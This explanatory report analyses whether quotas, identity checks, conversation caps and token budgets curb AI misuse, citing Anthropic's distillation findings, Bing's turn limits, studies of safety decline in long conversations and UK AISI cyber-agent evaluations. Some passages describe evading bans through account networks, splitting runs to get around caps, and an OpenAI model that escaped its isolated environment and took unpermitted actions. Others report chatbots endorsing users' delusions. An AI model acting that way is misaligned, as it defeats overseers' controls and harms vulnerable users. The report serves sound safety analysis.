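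Bans did not stop the supply either. Anthropic says that the proxy services replaced each banned account with a new one, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Elsewhere, hundreds of accounts sent variations of a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability, though each would look harmless alone. A quota may have helped indirectly by forcing the companies to spread their requests over more accounts, which gave Anthropic more connections to find.

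Detection can still come late. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already made over 13 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

### Slowing abuse, and slowing everyone else

The best argument for a quota is that it gives the provider time to notice misuse. In 2022, OpenAI listed token quotas and rate limits among the processes that help it monitor how customers use its models. If customers need approval for a higher quota, the provider may also discover that a customer's stated reason is false before any harm occurs.

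A quota also works well against people who won't go to much trouble. A teenager with one account can't make 50,000 abusive images in an evening if the limit is 50. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) argues generally for rate limits as a defence against large volumes of content from a single source. Such limits make producing content in bulk slower or more expensive, as spam controls do for email.

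The same paper warns that badly set limits can hinder genuine communication and favour people with abundant resources. This is a serious problem for safety, because the worst abusers of volume tend to have resources. A limit of 50 images stops a designer who needs 200 variations in an afternoon, while a propaganda agency can get around it by opening four accounts. The designer could do the same, but honest people usually don't want to break a provider's rules.

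People who reach a quota can also switch to another provider. Grok users only had to switch to a separate app from the same company. An open-weight image model has no quota once someone has downloaded it. Switching helps least with distillation, because a company that wants to copy Claude needs Claude's own answers. Controlling who has access is therefore worth more effort in that case.

### Identity checks and tiered access

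Identity checks make accounts harder to get and replace, which makes the same quota more effective. OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or an ID card "reduces risk further". A banned user then needs another card or another person's identity, which is harder to get than a new email address.

In the propaganda example, where an account cost $6.84, the quota had to be about three posts a day to make the hosted model as expensive as hiring writers. If checks raised the price of an account to $100, and accounts still lasted ten days, a quota of about 44 would have the same effect, and many honest users could work within that limit. This calculation assumes that the campaign can't use an open-weight model instead, so it is a better guide to distillation than to propaganda today.

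Checks also help the provider connect accounts, as the shared payment methods did in DeepSeek's case. OpenAI recommends that companies whose apps use its models send a "safety identifier" with each request, which is a scrambled form of the user's name or email address. This lets OpenAI trace abuse to one person without learning who it is, and can keep one user's misuse from disrupting access for everyone else on the app. But OpenAI can use the identifier to distinguish people only as well as the app does, so a person with five logins will normally have five identifiers.

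Tiered access gives different customers different quotas. OpenAI's *What are the rate limits for Image Generation?* says the company's current image limits depend on the model and the account's usage tier. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* suggests looser limits for users whose applications the provider has cleared as safe.

Suppose a provider allows ten posts a day in an account's first month and 1,000 a day afterwards. A propagandist whose accounts last only ten days never gets past the lower limit, so each usable post costs 9 cents in accounts instead of 0.1 cents. An honest customer has a frustrating month and then can work almost freely. This is much better than holding everyone to ten, because a banned abuser now loses a month's good record as well as the price of the account.

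Patient abusers can get round this by leaving accounts unused for a month or buying old ones. Special categories of customer are another weak point. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its educational accounts, security research programs and startup organisations, and has since tightened verification for all three. Tighter checks will take up some real students' and researchers' time, and a provider that asks for a credit card will lose some people who don't have one.

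## Do shorter conversations keep chatbots better behaved?

Some chatbots behave worse as a conversation gets longer, so ending conversations sooner probably prevents some harm. But much of the decline can come in the first few turns, and it depends heavily on the subject and the model. Microsoft placed the best-known session cap on Bing in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a count of harmful replies with and without such a cap.

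### Bing Chat

Microsoft began a limited preview of its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon posted disturbing replies from it. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married. It told another user that the year was still 2022 and that their phone must be faulty.

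After the first week, Microsoft reported that the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought it took a lot of prompting to make the model copy a user's tone, so most people wouldn't run into that problem.

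On 17 February, Microsoft introduced caps of five turns per session and 50 per day. It gave the confusion as its reason and added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, or roughly 25 turns. That figure doesn't show how many conversations ran to between six and 14 turns. The cap cut these short for no obvious gain, since a cap of 14 would also have prevented the trouble if it really began at 15 questions.

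Users asked for longer chats, and four days later Microsoft raised the caps to six and 60. Its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*, attributed the original caps to "a handful of cases". The caps rose to ten and 120 on 8 March, when Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi credited steady engineering progress, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*. They were 30 and 300 by 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

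Microsoft's five-turn cap must have ended any behaviour that appeared only after 15 questions. Its other effects are unknown, because Microsoft published no before-and-after figures and made other changes at the same time. Within about a week, for example, it had also adjusted chat behaviours that made replies seem defensive or adversarial.

The most important change was probably a tagging system. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains that the model sometimes couldn't distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, and that the tags helped it tell them apart. Microsoft then allowed sessions twice as long as the ones it had blamed for the trouble. So the cap may have been useful mainly while engineers worked on the cause.

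### Why a long conversation changes the answers

Because the software resends the conversation with each new message, the model's input fills up with its own earlier answers. A model tends to continue a text the way it began, so one hostile or overfamiliar reply makes another more likely. The same happens when an agent runs for a long time.

As a conversation gets longer, the developer's standing instructions, usually given at the start in a "system prompt", become a smaller part of the input. To predict the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that if the model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would fall in inverse proportion to the length of the text. A 500-token prompt would get 25% of the attention in a text of 2,000 tokens and 2.5% in one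 of 20,000.

An earlier paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), observed a similar decline in a small Llama 2 model, where the prompt's share of attention dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within each turn. But attention is an imperfect guide to influence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem* warns that some tokens receive a lot of attention without passing on anything from the prompt.

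Forgetting also can't explain every failure. In the experiments of *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models broke users' constraints in conversations of only six turns, which filled at most 6.3% of the text the models could take in. This may be partly because the models adapted to the latest message at the expense of the original brief. Bing's limit was also six turns after the company first raised it, so a cap that tight would not have prevented these failures.

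### Accuracy drops at the second turn

The largest experiment on conversation length measured accuracy rather than safety. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming and arithmetic, into pieces. In one problem about a boy making snowballs for a fight, the simulated user first asks how long he needs, and only later mentions how many he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

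In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models performed 39% worse on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the wording didn't cause the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

In a smaller test with two of the models, the drop appeared even when the instruction was split into just two pieces. A session cap could prevent that only by forbidding multi-turn conversation altogether. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and they report a method that greatly reduces it. If they are right, clarifying the request would help more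 than shortening the chat.

Chatbots' behavior can also worsen gradually. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models kept to users' constraints over 50 turns. When the user added or replaced constraints, performance fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last.

### Safety under a persistent user

Getting a sum wrong is different from giving dangerous advice. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured safety directly with three open-weight models and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. This is the share of replies it labelled safe:

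| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, between 67% and 75% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply. A six-turn cap would therefore have prevented only the remaining quarter to a third, and a hostile user needs just one useful answer. But the cap would also have made the user start a new conversation every six turns, which is a real obstacle if the model nearly always refuses at the start. How often it refuses at the start is uncertain, because the first column seems to rest on only 20 replies per row. A model that gave an unsafe first reply 10% of the time would still have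 a 12% chance of giving 20 safe ones in a row.

Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline, since user pressure and model concessions also built up as the conversations went on. They found that the simulated user's messages generally became safer while the model's replies became less safe. This suggests that the conversation history mattered as well as the latest message, although a classifier can easily miss a harmful purpose behind mild wording.

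### Safety with vulnerable users

Most people who come to harm in long chats aren't trying to break the model's rules. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model up to 20 consecutive messages from a transcript and judged its next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the reply failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the model was also given the preceding 350 messages.

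If the extra messages caused the whole increase, starting a new conversation would have prevented about 27% of the failures in the longer conversations. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the problem was already present within 20 messages.

The extra messages added disturbing content as well as length, so Moore and colleagues also tried to separate the two. After adjusting for how often the chatbot in the transcript had already behaved the same way, they found that 100 more messages were associated with about 4 points more delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, and 4 points less discouragement of harm. They found no clear change in flattery or in actively facilitating harm. Most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, so the tested models were continuing another model's bad conversation, which they might never have got into themselves.

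Differences between models can outweigh length. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with distressed users, with and without delusions. With delusional users, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. When users had no delusions, every model stayed below 6%. The failures arose as models accepted more and more of the user's premises. Because GPT-5.5 rarely endorsed delusions, capping it at five turns could have prevented very little in these conversations.

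How much a chatbot drifts also depends on the subject of the conversation. In simulated conversations in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models drifted away from their normal assistant persona when users discussed emotional problems or AI consciousness, but only slightly in coding and writing conversations. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) also found differences between subjects in 449 sessions designed for older adults' care. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of replies that drifted off course rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In social sessions, it never exceeded 11%.

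A general session cap would end harmless long conversations along with dangerous ones. A programmer, for example, may need 60 turns to fix a fault, with little risk that the chatbot's behavior will drift. Capping only emotional conversations would be more selective, but the provider would have to judge content to identify them.

Bad behaviour can also be correlated with long conversations because it makes them longer. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations in which the chatbot professed affection or misrepresented its sentience were twice as long as others. A user who believes that a chatbot loves them has a reason to keep talking. If the behaviour does lengthen conversations, the correlation would overstate how much harm length itself causes, though a cap could still interrupt these conversations.

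### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards.

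OpenAI chose to strengthen its safeguards rather than cap conversations. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would automatically send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which followed safety rules more consistently in the company's tests. OpenAI later claimed over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

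OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes that year improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the rates themselves. A rate that rises by half can't have started above 67%, so these deliberately difficult test cases must have been much harder than the ones behind the 95% claim. Both sets of figures are OpenAI's own, and neither measures how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

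### Time limits and break reminders

Time limits mostly apply to young users. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit further. At one exchange a minute, two hours allows 120 exchanges, more than twice as many as in the longest conversations Salmani and Lewis tested. The limit could reduce the time a teenager spends with a chatbot, but it was far too high to prevent the decline they measured.

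A daily limit also does little about attachment that builds up over months, as reportedly happened before a teenager's suicide that led to a lawsuit against Character.AI. Ending open-ended chat for minors addresses this more directly, provided the company can tell who is under 18.

The law has so far relied more on reminders than on limits. California and New York both require reminders, but neither state's rule makes the conversation stop. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots must remind users they know are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours. New York requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a person, at the start and at least every three hours after that.

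ChatGPT has had break reminders for all users since August 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* describes them as gentle nudges during long chats. A reminder may help someone notice how late it is, but it doesn't change what the model receives. If the user takes a break and returns to the same chat, the model still receives the same history.

### When the limit comes in a crisis

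The most serious objection to a fixed limit on conversation length is that it may abandon someone in distress. A person may take 30 messages to say that they are thinking of suicide, and the limit could end the conversation at the next message. They might take this as a rejection, or lose the only conversation they were willing to have. But a long conversation may by then be making things worse, as the transcripts in *DelusionEval* show, and the number of messages isn't enough to determine which is happening.

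One alternative is to clear the context but let the person keep chatting. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that corrections can slow drift but never reverse it while the old material remains in the context. But clearing the context also deletes the warning signs, so a later question about medicines might look innocent. To address this, OpenAI uses a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In principle, this keeps the warning without the model's bad replies. However, users can bring back the other old material themselves. Some people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory from one session to the next.

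The developer can also remind the model of its instructions during the conversation. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) notes that replacing a constraint partway through restores compliance to its initial level, but compliance then declines faster. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, restating all the earlier information at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when the model got everything at once.

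The other option is to hand the person over to a human. ChatGPT gives people who express suicidal intent a crisis line number, and in 2025 OpenAI was exploring ways to connect them to therapists or a trusted contact. Its human reviewers handled threats to other people, but it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect privacy. The person still has to call the crisis line themselves. A provider that insists on a hard limit could at least suspend it when someone mentions suicide, until they have reached somebody.

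## Does a token budget limit what an AI agent can do?

A token budget limits what an agent can do, especially on long tasks. But it limits useful long tasks about as much as harmful ones, and the same budget will probably restrain next year's models much less than today's.

The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 2026 it published several studies of how agents' success rises with the number of tokens they may use. AISI wanted to know whether evaluators were stopping their tests too early and so underestimating the models. It didn't test token budgets as a safety control, so applying its results to that use requires some inference.

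### How the institute measured it

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies, covering up to 12 models and seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, they reused earlier AISI data, which covered ten models on one and five on the other. Each model attempted every task five times under each set of conditions.

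The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens for academic questions to 100 million for the longest cyberattack. They count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Most of the total is probably earlier history being sent to the model again. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model wrote.

The researchers gave the model the full budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, instead of rerunning each task at every smaller budget. If it succeeded after 12 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at any budget below that. This saves a lot of computing, but it gave the model no incentive to use fewer tokens. Someone facing a real cap of 10 million tokens could tell the agent to work more efficiently, so the results may overstate what a cap would prevent.

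### Cyberattacks on a smaller budget

AISI's "narrow" cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in which an agent must find and exploit a security flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of these tasks, and up to 50 million for some. A cap of 10 million would therefore have kept agents from solving about one task in 12. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

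A tighter cap would lower an agent's success rate, but only gradually. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, halving the budget to 25 million would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%. To get it down to 5%, a provider would have to cut the budget from 50 million tokens to 2 million.

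Budgets matter more for long attacks. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. None of the models it tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. A later version succeeded in six of ten.

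A cap of 20 million tokens would have prevented all of those complete attacks. But an attacker may do a lot of damage without finishing. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, completed 16. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on this network and a simulated industrial one, found that progress rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied. A smaller budget therefore tends to cut an attack short without preventing it.

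These simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. A real, well-defended network would probably take more tokens to attack, so a cap might prevent more there than the tests suggest.

### How much shorter the tasks become

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, which is 80% in AISI's estimates. For the most capable models, AISI estimates a time horizon on the narrow cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A budget 20 times smaller makes the time horizon about seven times shorter. AISI also reports that one recent model's time horizon falls from around 4 hours to around 40 minutes, a factor of six.

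If the relationship is smooth between those two budgets, the time horizon is proportional to the budget to the power of 0.65, so halving the budget would shorten the time horizon by about 36%.

The 14-hour figure is rough because AISI had to extrapolate beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

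The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with some of AISI's other results. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. AISI fits a curve to the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks can lower a model's time horizon even if it does well on the longest ones. The two estimates may also cover different models. But the 2.5-million-token cap did not limit Mythos Preview to two-hour tasks.

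AISI also measured the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each task. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The minimum grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that would take a person seven times as long therefore needs about four to seven times as many tokens.

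This power law is based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the time horizon depends on how reliably a model succeeds. By the power law alone, a budget 20 times smaller would make the longest possible task at least 20 times shorter, but the time horizon becomes only seven times shorter. This is probably because agents with 50 million tokens fail many long tasks for lack of ability, so taking away some of their tokens makes less difference.

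AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. Under the power law, an hour's work should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a minute's, but the rule of thumb implies about 1,000 times as many, so it is best read as a very rough guide.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people often confuse two reasons for using more tokens: a larger task involves more work, and an agent can use more tokens on the same task to improve its chances, for example by rechecking its answer. A cap limits larger tasks more reliably, because an agent can skip some checks but has to carry out every step of a long attack.

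### Harmless work on the same budget

For a cap to be selective, harmful tasks have to need large budgets more than useful tasks do. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget that other evaluators typically allow on each harmless benchmark with the larger one they used themselves:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
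| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

A cap of 16,000 tokens would have almost no effect on performance in medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within that limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program, and least when it gets little feedback.

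In mathematics, however, the FrontierMath score rises 11.7 points with ten times as many tokens. In the cyber suite, agents solved a further 8% of tasks when the budget rose fivefold, from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which corresponds to about 11 points for a tenfold increase. By this comparison, a cap would hold back mathematicians about as much as hackers, a selectivity of around 1. The comparison is crude because the budgets differ and the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain is between one and two problems.

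On software tasks, the gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. In the table, the same benchmarks gain about a point or less because evaluators already allow up to 7.3 million tokens on one and 16 million on the other. At those budgets, the models have already made most of the gain.

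The effect of a safety cap therefore depends heavily on its level. A cap of 1 million tokens would do real damage to programming work. On these figures, a cap of 16 million looks highly selective. It would have stopped every complete attack on "The Last Ones" while lowering the SWE-Bench Pro score by only 0.3 points. It would not have affected the other four harmless benchmarks, because the researchers never ran them past 10 million tokens.

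Unfortunately, this is partly because the benchmarks include few long, useful tasks. AISI mentions MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test to do work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. A cap of 16 million would prevent that work as well as the 20-hour attack. The power law covers both software and cyber tasks, and a token budget restricts them by length, regardless of purpose.

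A token budget is least selective within cybersecurity, because a company looking for holes in its own network needs an agent to do much the same work as an attacker's agent, with about the same number of tokens. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. A budget would slow defenders down too, and they are less likely than an attacker to open extra accounts to get around it.

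### One long run or many short ones

A user can allocate the same number of tokens serially, to one long run, or in parallel, to several independent runs. A cap on each run limits only serial use. If short runs work as well as a long one, the user can avoid the cap by running the task several times.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that used a tenth each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

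| Benchmark | Total budget, in tokens | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 63% | 65% |

Splitting the budget across attempts helps most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where each attempt is a new answer to a question. The other three benchmarks are stateful: the agent's steps change an environment, and later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that has spent a million tokens working out how a program works loses what it learned when it starts again.

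Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies relatively little from one successful run to the next. If a task nearly always takes between 8 million and 12 million tokens, a run of 10 million succeeds about half the time, but ten runs of 1 million almost never succeed, because each stops long before the agent could finish. Success across a benchmark still rises smoothly with the budget, because different tasks become possible at different budgets.

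The total budget matters for the same reason. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total reached somewhere between 23 million and 30 million tokens, or at least 2.3 million per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a total of 219,000 tokens was enough.

This weakens the case for a cap on each run, even on stateful tasks. With a cap of 3 million tokens, a programmer who tried a SWE-Bench Pro task ten times would do slightly better than one who made a single run of 30 million. The user has to recognise which attempt worked, but that's easy when the goal is to break into something. The cap is effective only against tasks that need more tokens in one run than it allows, such as "The Last Ones". A cap on the total across all of a user's runs would be harder to get round, but it would be a quota, so its effectiveness would depend on how easily people can get more accounts.

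The researchers started every run from scratch, and a real attacker may not have to. If an agent has already got into a network when its budget runs out, the next run may still be able to use that access. Agents in the tests also continued from summaries of their own earlier work, so a user could probably save such a summary and give it to a new agent, which would lose some detail but not everything.

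It is uncertain how well agents could carry out a long attack by handing work from one to the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that dividing work among several agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on tasks whose steps had to follow in sequence. Those agents worked as a team rather than one after another, so the result is only indirect evidence that handing work over lowers performance. Splitting a task into smaller parts faces a similar difficulty when each step depends on the state left by earlier ones.

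Newer models gain less from restarting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A cap on each run might therefore limit the newest models more than older ones, relative to what each could do without a cap.

### Why a fixed budget weakens

A token budget that keeps an agent's abilities below a dangerous level today won't do so for long, because newer models get more done with the same number of tokens. For models released over the past year, the time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

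This makes it possible to estimate how long a cap delays progress. Cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million shortens the time horizon from 14 hours to 2. Getting back to 14 hours takes about 2.8 doublings, so models limited to 2.5 million tokens would reach it in six to eight and a half months. At the slower pace AISI estimated in February 2026, one doubling every 4.7 months, it would take a little over a year.

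To hold the time horizon at 2 hours, a provider would have to cut the token budget by almost two-thirds every time the time horizon would otherwise have doubled. After four doublings, which would take nine months to a year, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would have fallen to about 35,000, which is too few for most of the work people want agents to do. This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the relationship between budget and time horizon holds far below the budgets AISI tested.

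Part of the improvement comes from efficiency. The analysis by McFadyen and colleagues implies that, on the cyber tasks each model could solve, the newest model (April 2026) used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest (April 2025). On the 27 tasks that all the models could solve, it used about 40% as many. If total token use also fell to 40%, a cap of 10 million would now allow what a cap of 25 million allowed a year earlier. But the researchers found no clear gain in efficiency on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

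Most of the progress came from newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. But AISI says that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

At the same time, newer models make better use of large budgets. The Decoder reports that with 50 million tokens, the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, faster than with 2.5 million. The gap between capped and uncapped models is therefore growing, so a cap prevents more than it used to. But capped models also become more dangerous every few months, and their abilities determine whether a provider stays below a fixed level of danger.

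Falling prices weaken budgets further. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of AI performance falls by a factor of 73 a year. This median estimate is very uncertain. Another method gave a factor of 27 without an outlier and about 32,000 with it. At a factor of 73, work that costs $60 today would cost about 82 cents in a year.

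A budget set in money, like the spending cap that Avilla describes, allows more tokens as prices fall. A budget set in tokens allows the same number per run, but many capped runs become cheaper to buy. Cost isn't much of an obstacle for an attacker even now. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60.

### Long runs and unauthorised actions

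An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, and a long run gives it more chances to do so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. During limited use inside OpenAI, it took actions it had no permission to take, in one case after spending an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment.

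A budget that ran out within the hour would have prevented that action. It is less clear whether shorter runs reduce such actions overall. Suppose an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised for every million tokens it uses. A run of 50 million tokens then has a 4.9% chance of including at least one such action, and a run of 2.5 million has a 0.25% chance. But if the user restarts the agent until the work is done, and that takes 20 runs of 2.5 million tokens, the total chance is still 4.9%.

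Shorter runs would help if the risk per token rises as a run goes on. OpenAI's models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs, which is some reason to think the risk does rise. Training them to retain instructions better produced a model that stayed within its instructions for longer. Chatbots drift in a similar way over long conversations. The summaries that replace an agent's earlier history may also contribute, since they can leave out instructions.

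Persistence could have a similar effect. An agent that has tried 50 ways round a restriction can rule out the ones that failed, while a new run would have to start from nothing unless someone gave it the earlier run's notes. However, OpenAI doesn't report how often unauthorised actions occurred in runs of different lengths, so its account doesn't show how much a shorter limit would have helped.

OpenAI addressed the problem without shortening the runs. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model further and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of steps can lead to something a user would never approve even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

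OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and says it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. These are the company's own judgements, and it published no rates. But a monitor like this is likely to be much more selective than a token budget, because it lets an agent that is behaving well keep working for days.

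A budget might still be useful as a checkpoint, because a pause like the one in Avilla's spending cap lets a person check the work before allowing more. In a run of 50 million tokens with a pause every 2.5 million, someone would review the agent's work 19 times before it finished. These reviews take time, and people who approve one harmless pause after another may stop reading carefully. Reviews also can't catch every harmful action in time, because a command that deletes a company's files may take fewer than 20 tokens and could come right after a pause.

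## Do caps stop attacks that make a model run on?

Caps limit the damage from these attacks but don't stop them. The attacker sends or plants an input that makes a model generate far more than the task needs, which slows the service for other people or runs up the operator's bill. The excess output is itself the harm, so a cap reduces the harm whenever it cuts that output short. Customers also have good reason to set a low cap, because their own money is often at stake. However, a cap on each request limits the total bill only if the number of requests is also limited.

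### Answers that don't end

In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that make a model as unlikely as possible to produce the token that ends its answer. Their prompts are usually 32 tokens long and don't have to make sense. The search requires access to the model's parameters, so the team tested 13 open models, none newer than 2023.

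The cap largely determined how many tokens each hostile prompt could waste. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, a small chat model called Samantha averaged 232 tokens (including the prompt) on ordinary prompts and 944 on hostile ones. With a cap of 4,096, it averaged 314 and 3,952. The lower cap therefore cut output on hostile prompts by about three-quarters, and only about 2% of ordinary answers reached it.

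These results come from a setting where the software nearly always picks the most likely token. With more randomness, Samantha's average output on hostile prompts fell from 944 tokens to 406. For two other models, the researchers partly offset this effect by adding a plain request for a long answer.

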